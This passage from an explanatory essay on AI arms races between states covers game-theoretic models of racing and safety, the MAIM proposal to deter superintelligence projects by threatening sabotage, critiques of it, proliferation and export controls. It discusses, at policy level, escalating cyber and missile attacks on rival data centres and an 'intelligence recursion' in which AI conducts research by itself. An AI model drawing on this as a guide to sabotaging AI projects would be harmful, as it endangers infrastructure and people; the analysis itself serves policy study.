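| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead can't tell whether cutting corners will help. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk, so a disaster is likely only if both are weak. When both capabilities are known, two strong teams may also take large risks if their capabilities are close. Shared knowledge is therefore usually more dangerous than private knowledge between bitter enemies, but it can be safer when enmity is lower, as in the last row.

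The better team always wins in that model. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, using a number m for how decisive a small advantage is. If two states' performance levels, meaning capability minus safety, are k1 and k2, the first wins with probability:

exp(m × k1) / [exp(m × k1) + exp(m × k2)]

A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6 and 73 percent when m is 10. A higher m therefore makes it more tempting to give up safety for speed, and risk generally rises with m. In the paper's main example, knowing the rival's capability reduces the risk when m is below about 6 and increases it when m is higher. It reduces the risk mainly because a state that learns it is far behind may stop sacrificing safety to try to win. At higher values of m, the danger from two states learning that they are close outweighs this benefit.

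Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the case where each side knows the other's capability also describes a world in which espionage makes secrets impossible to keep. AI-assisted spying could bring us closer to that world. They expect a race's decisiveness, m, to be low in new fields and high when a technology is a version of an existing one. A race to copy a proven weapon should therefore be more decisive than a race to invent one, which makes mutual spying more dangerous when both sides are close to finishing.

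The first atomic bomb fits the claim that countries spend more and take greater risks when they are more certain what a weapon requires. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. Once the estimates had narrowed, the United States greatly increased its funding and went ahead with the first test, even though the physicist Edward Teller had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. But the war had also become more urgent by then, so we can't tell whether greater certainty caused the change.

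Fast copying also means the loser of a race may build and test the technology, a possibility the basic models leave out. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety affect the outcome, both sides became less careful, because each bears the full burden of its caution but gets only part of the benefit. In the version where neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, suppose enmity is 0.9 and both states' safety matters equally. They then choose 55 percent as much safety as they would if only the winner's mattered.

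### Threatening to sabotage an AI project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states could deter each other from seeking dominance through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, no state would try to build superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at almost all mental work, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

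The threatened attacks would escalate. A rival might begin by covertly interfering with a model's training, move on to open cyberattacks and then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) identifies the clearest trigger as an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that AI carries out entirely by itself. The worry is that a state with such a system might quickly develop weapons that remove its rivals' nuclear protection.

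Critics argue that this trigger would be hard to recognise because AI takes over research gradually, so a state could advance without ever clearly crossing a line. MIRI, an American research institute that favours halting advanced AI development, adds in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a recursion might be too fast for anyone to respond to. It would prefer an earlier and more visible trigger, such as the concentration of advanced chips in data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, and that deterrence can work without exact lines. For example, American officials have never specified exactly which cyberattacks might bring a nuclear response, but no rival has brought down the country's power grid.

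That comparison is only partly convincing. A blackout is obvious, but a rival might have to judge from stolen emails how much of a laboratory's research is now done by AI. Greater uncertainty makes a state more likely to attack a project that poses no immediate threat.

Sabotage also seems unlikely to stop a project. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. A company can restore a corrupted training run from an earlier saved copy. In war games that MIRI describes, the two sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them. War games reflect their players' assumptions, but the Iranian case also suggests that delay is the realistic aim.

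Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the best AI needs enormous data centres that can't easily be built underground and chip supplies that a powerful state could block for months or years. Mazarr seems to be thinking of disabling a country's entire AI industry, and Hendrycks and Khoja of disrupting one large project, which takes far fewer strikes. But a country with many data centres can move the project.

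An attacker also has to consider retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a 2018 American policy document left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore accept the risk of American dominance later rather than risk nuclear war now. Hendrycks and Khoja say that many such dangers come from the race itself, and that agreed warnings and inspections would make the race less volatile.

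Mazarr would prefer that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, then protect and disperse their data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the American AI industry more resilient, along with finding ways to counter new weapons that a rival develops with AI. Making AI projects more resilient conflicts with MAIM, which works only if they stay vulnerable.

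### Sabotage when the lead will vanish anyway

The case for sabotage assumes that the leader would otherwise get far ahead and stay there. Wildeford and Delaney think theft might prevent this, because China could probably steal an American model if it wanted to. A rival that expects to have an equal model soon has less reason to risk war by destroying the leader's.

Suppose a rival suffers one unit of harm for each month the leader stays ahead, and that sabotage would delay the leader by twelve months but bring the rival eight units of harm, including the risk of retaliation. If the rival would need 24 months to catch up, sabotage would spare it twelve units and be worthwhile. If it could copy the leader's AI within six months, sabotage would spare it at most six units and would not be worthwhile. In general, the benefit of sabotage is the monthly harm multiplied by the delay or the expected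 lead, whichever is shorter.

The main reply is that a lead of a few months could become a large lead in capability if progress accelerated. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article makes this point, while accepting that a reliably small gap would weaken the case for sabotage. If AI research became ten times faster during a recursion, six months would bring five years of ordinary progress. Each month of the lead could then do much more harm, and the leader might use its new abilities to keep the rival out of its networks.

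Pruet and colleagues similarly argue that a state that is behind has little reason to attack if more computing power brings only gradual improvements, but more reason if a small lead could suddenly become decisive. Fast copying therefore makes sabotage less attractive only if the trailing state has enough chips to use what it copies and trusts that it can keep copying when progress is fastest.

Theft and sabotage both require access to the leading company's network, so a company that finds an intruder near its stored model can't be sure whether the intruder wants to copy the model or corrupt it. Security good enough to stop both could make a desperate rival more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of both disrupting its rivals' work and stealing their best models.

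### Copying by other countries

Weapons rarely stay with the two leading powers. Bas and Coe note that competition between great powers can cause wars elsewhere, because a weapon these powers develop for use against each other may upset the balance between smaller countries. Imported muskets similarly upset the balance between Māori tribes.

The spread of a weapon can create more unequal rivalries before it removes them. When one of ten countries has the weapon, there are nine pairs in which only one side has it. When five have it, each can be paired with five that don't, which makes 25 unequal pairs. When all ten have it, there are none. Faster copying shortens the period of inequality if every country can copy. But if AI helps only the five with good engineers and factories, the 25 unequal pairs may remain for decades.

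The country that leads in a weapon may also help to spread it. If it expects its main rival to have a copy within a year, it gains less by refusing to sell the weapon to allies, and a sale brings in money and influence. The buyer's neighbours may then look for a supplier of their own. *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Black, 2026) includes faster proliferation and stronger armed groups among the ways military AI could make the world less stable. The Yemeni group that used Claude for missile work is an early example.

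More competitors can also make a race less safe, because the leader is more likely to have someone close behind. With enmity at 1, μ at 2 and all capabilities known, the formula from Armstrong and colleagues gives a 42 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 67 percent with five. The least cautious project can also decide the outcome for everyone. If each project independently had a 5 percent chance of releasing something dangerous, the chance that at least one would do so would be 10 percent with two projects and 40 percent with ten. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence, though few of them could have afforded to train one of today's best models.

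### What secrecy and export controls buy

In the hypothetical theft of a drone vision system, perfect security would have delayed the thief by 6.4 months. But secrecy also slows the leader's own engineers. If it makes them 10 percent slower on a five-year project, the weapon arrives six months late. Secrecy may not be worth that delay for a complex weapon that a rival couldn't copy even with the files.

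Export controls work best when a rival needs equipment that it can't make. In the example where the follower has an equally good AI model but runs a tenth as many copies, the shortage of chips accounted for about 45 months of its delay on a project limited by computing power, but only about one month on projects limited by ideas or physical tests. Controls can also fail suddenly, as they did in the early 1980s when the Japanese company Toshiba Machine secretly sold the Soviet Union the precision milling machines that the Soviets lacked for making quiet submarine propellers.

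Gaining time in these ways can also lead a state to misjudge its rival. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped that the United States would give up an apparently hopeless race, but Soviet secrecy kept American officials from checking the claim. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. It went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, who think that credible information about the small Soviet force might have prevented the race. But the United States continued its build-up after it learned of its mistake, so misjudgement can't explain all of it.

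Secrecy can also prevent a race. South Africa began developing nuclear weapons in secret in the 1970s and had built six by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that hiding the programme avoided a race with its rivals, who didn't know how far behind they were.

Governments can sometimes reveal how advanced their AI is without revealing how they built it. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest checking the location of AI chips and using AI to help inspect data centres. These checks would show how much computing power a rival had, but not how good its algorithms were. Emery-Xu and colleagues' reasoning implies that such openness is most useful early in a race or when one side is far behind, and could be harmful when two bitter rivals are almost level. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that secrecy also makes public debate about the dangers harder within a country.

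A leader could also share some discoveries in return for the follower's agreement not to pursue a dangerous technology, as described in *The IAEA Solution*, another paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Faster copying weakens this bargain, because the follower has less reason to give anything up for discoveries it could soon steal or work out for itself.

Export controls reduce the leader's fear of being overtaken but give the follower more reason to sabotage the leader. In the sabotage example, a follower that expected to copy the leader's AI in six months had no reason to attack. If controls raised that to twelve months, sabotage would spare the follower twelve units of harm and cause it eight. Controls also encourage a follower to smuggle chips, rent computing power abroad and spread its work over small sites. This makes its progress harder to measure, so the leader may have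 a longer lead but be less sure when it will end.
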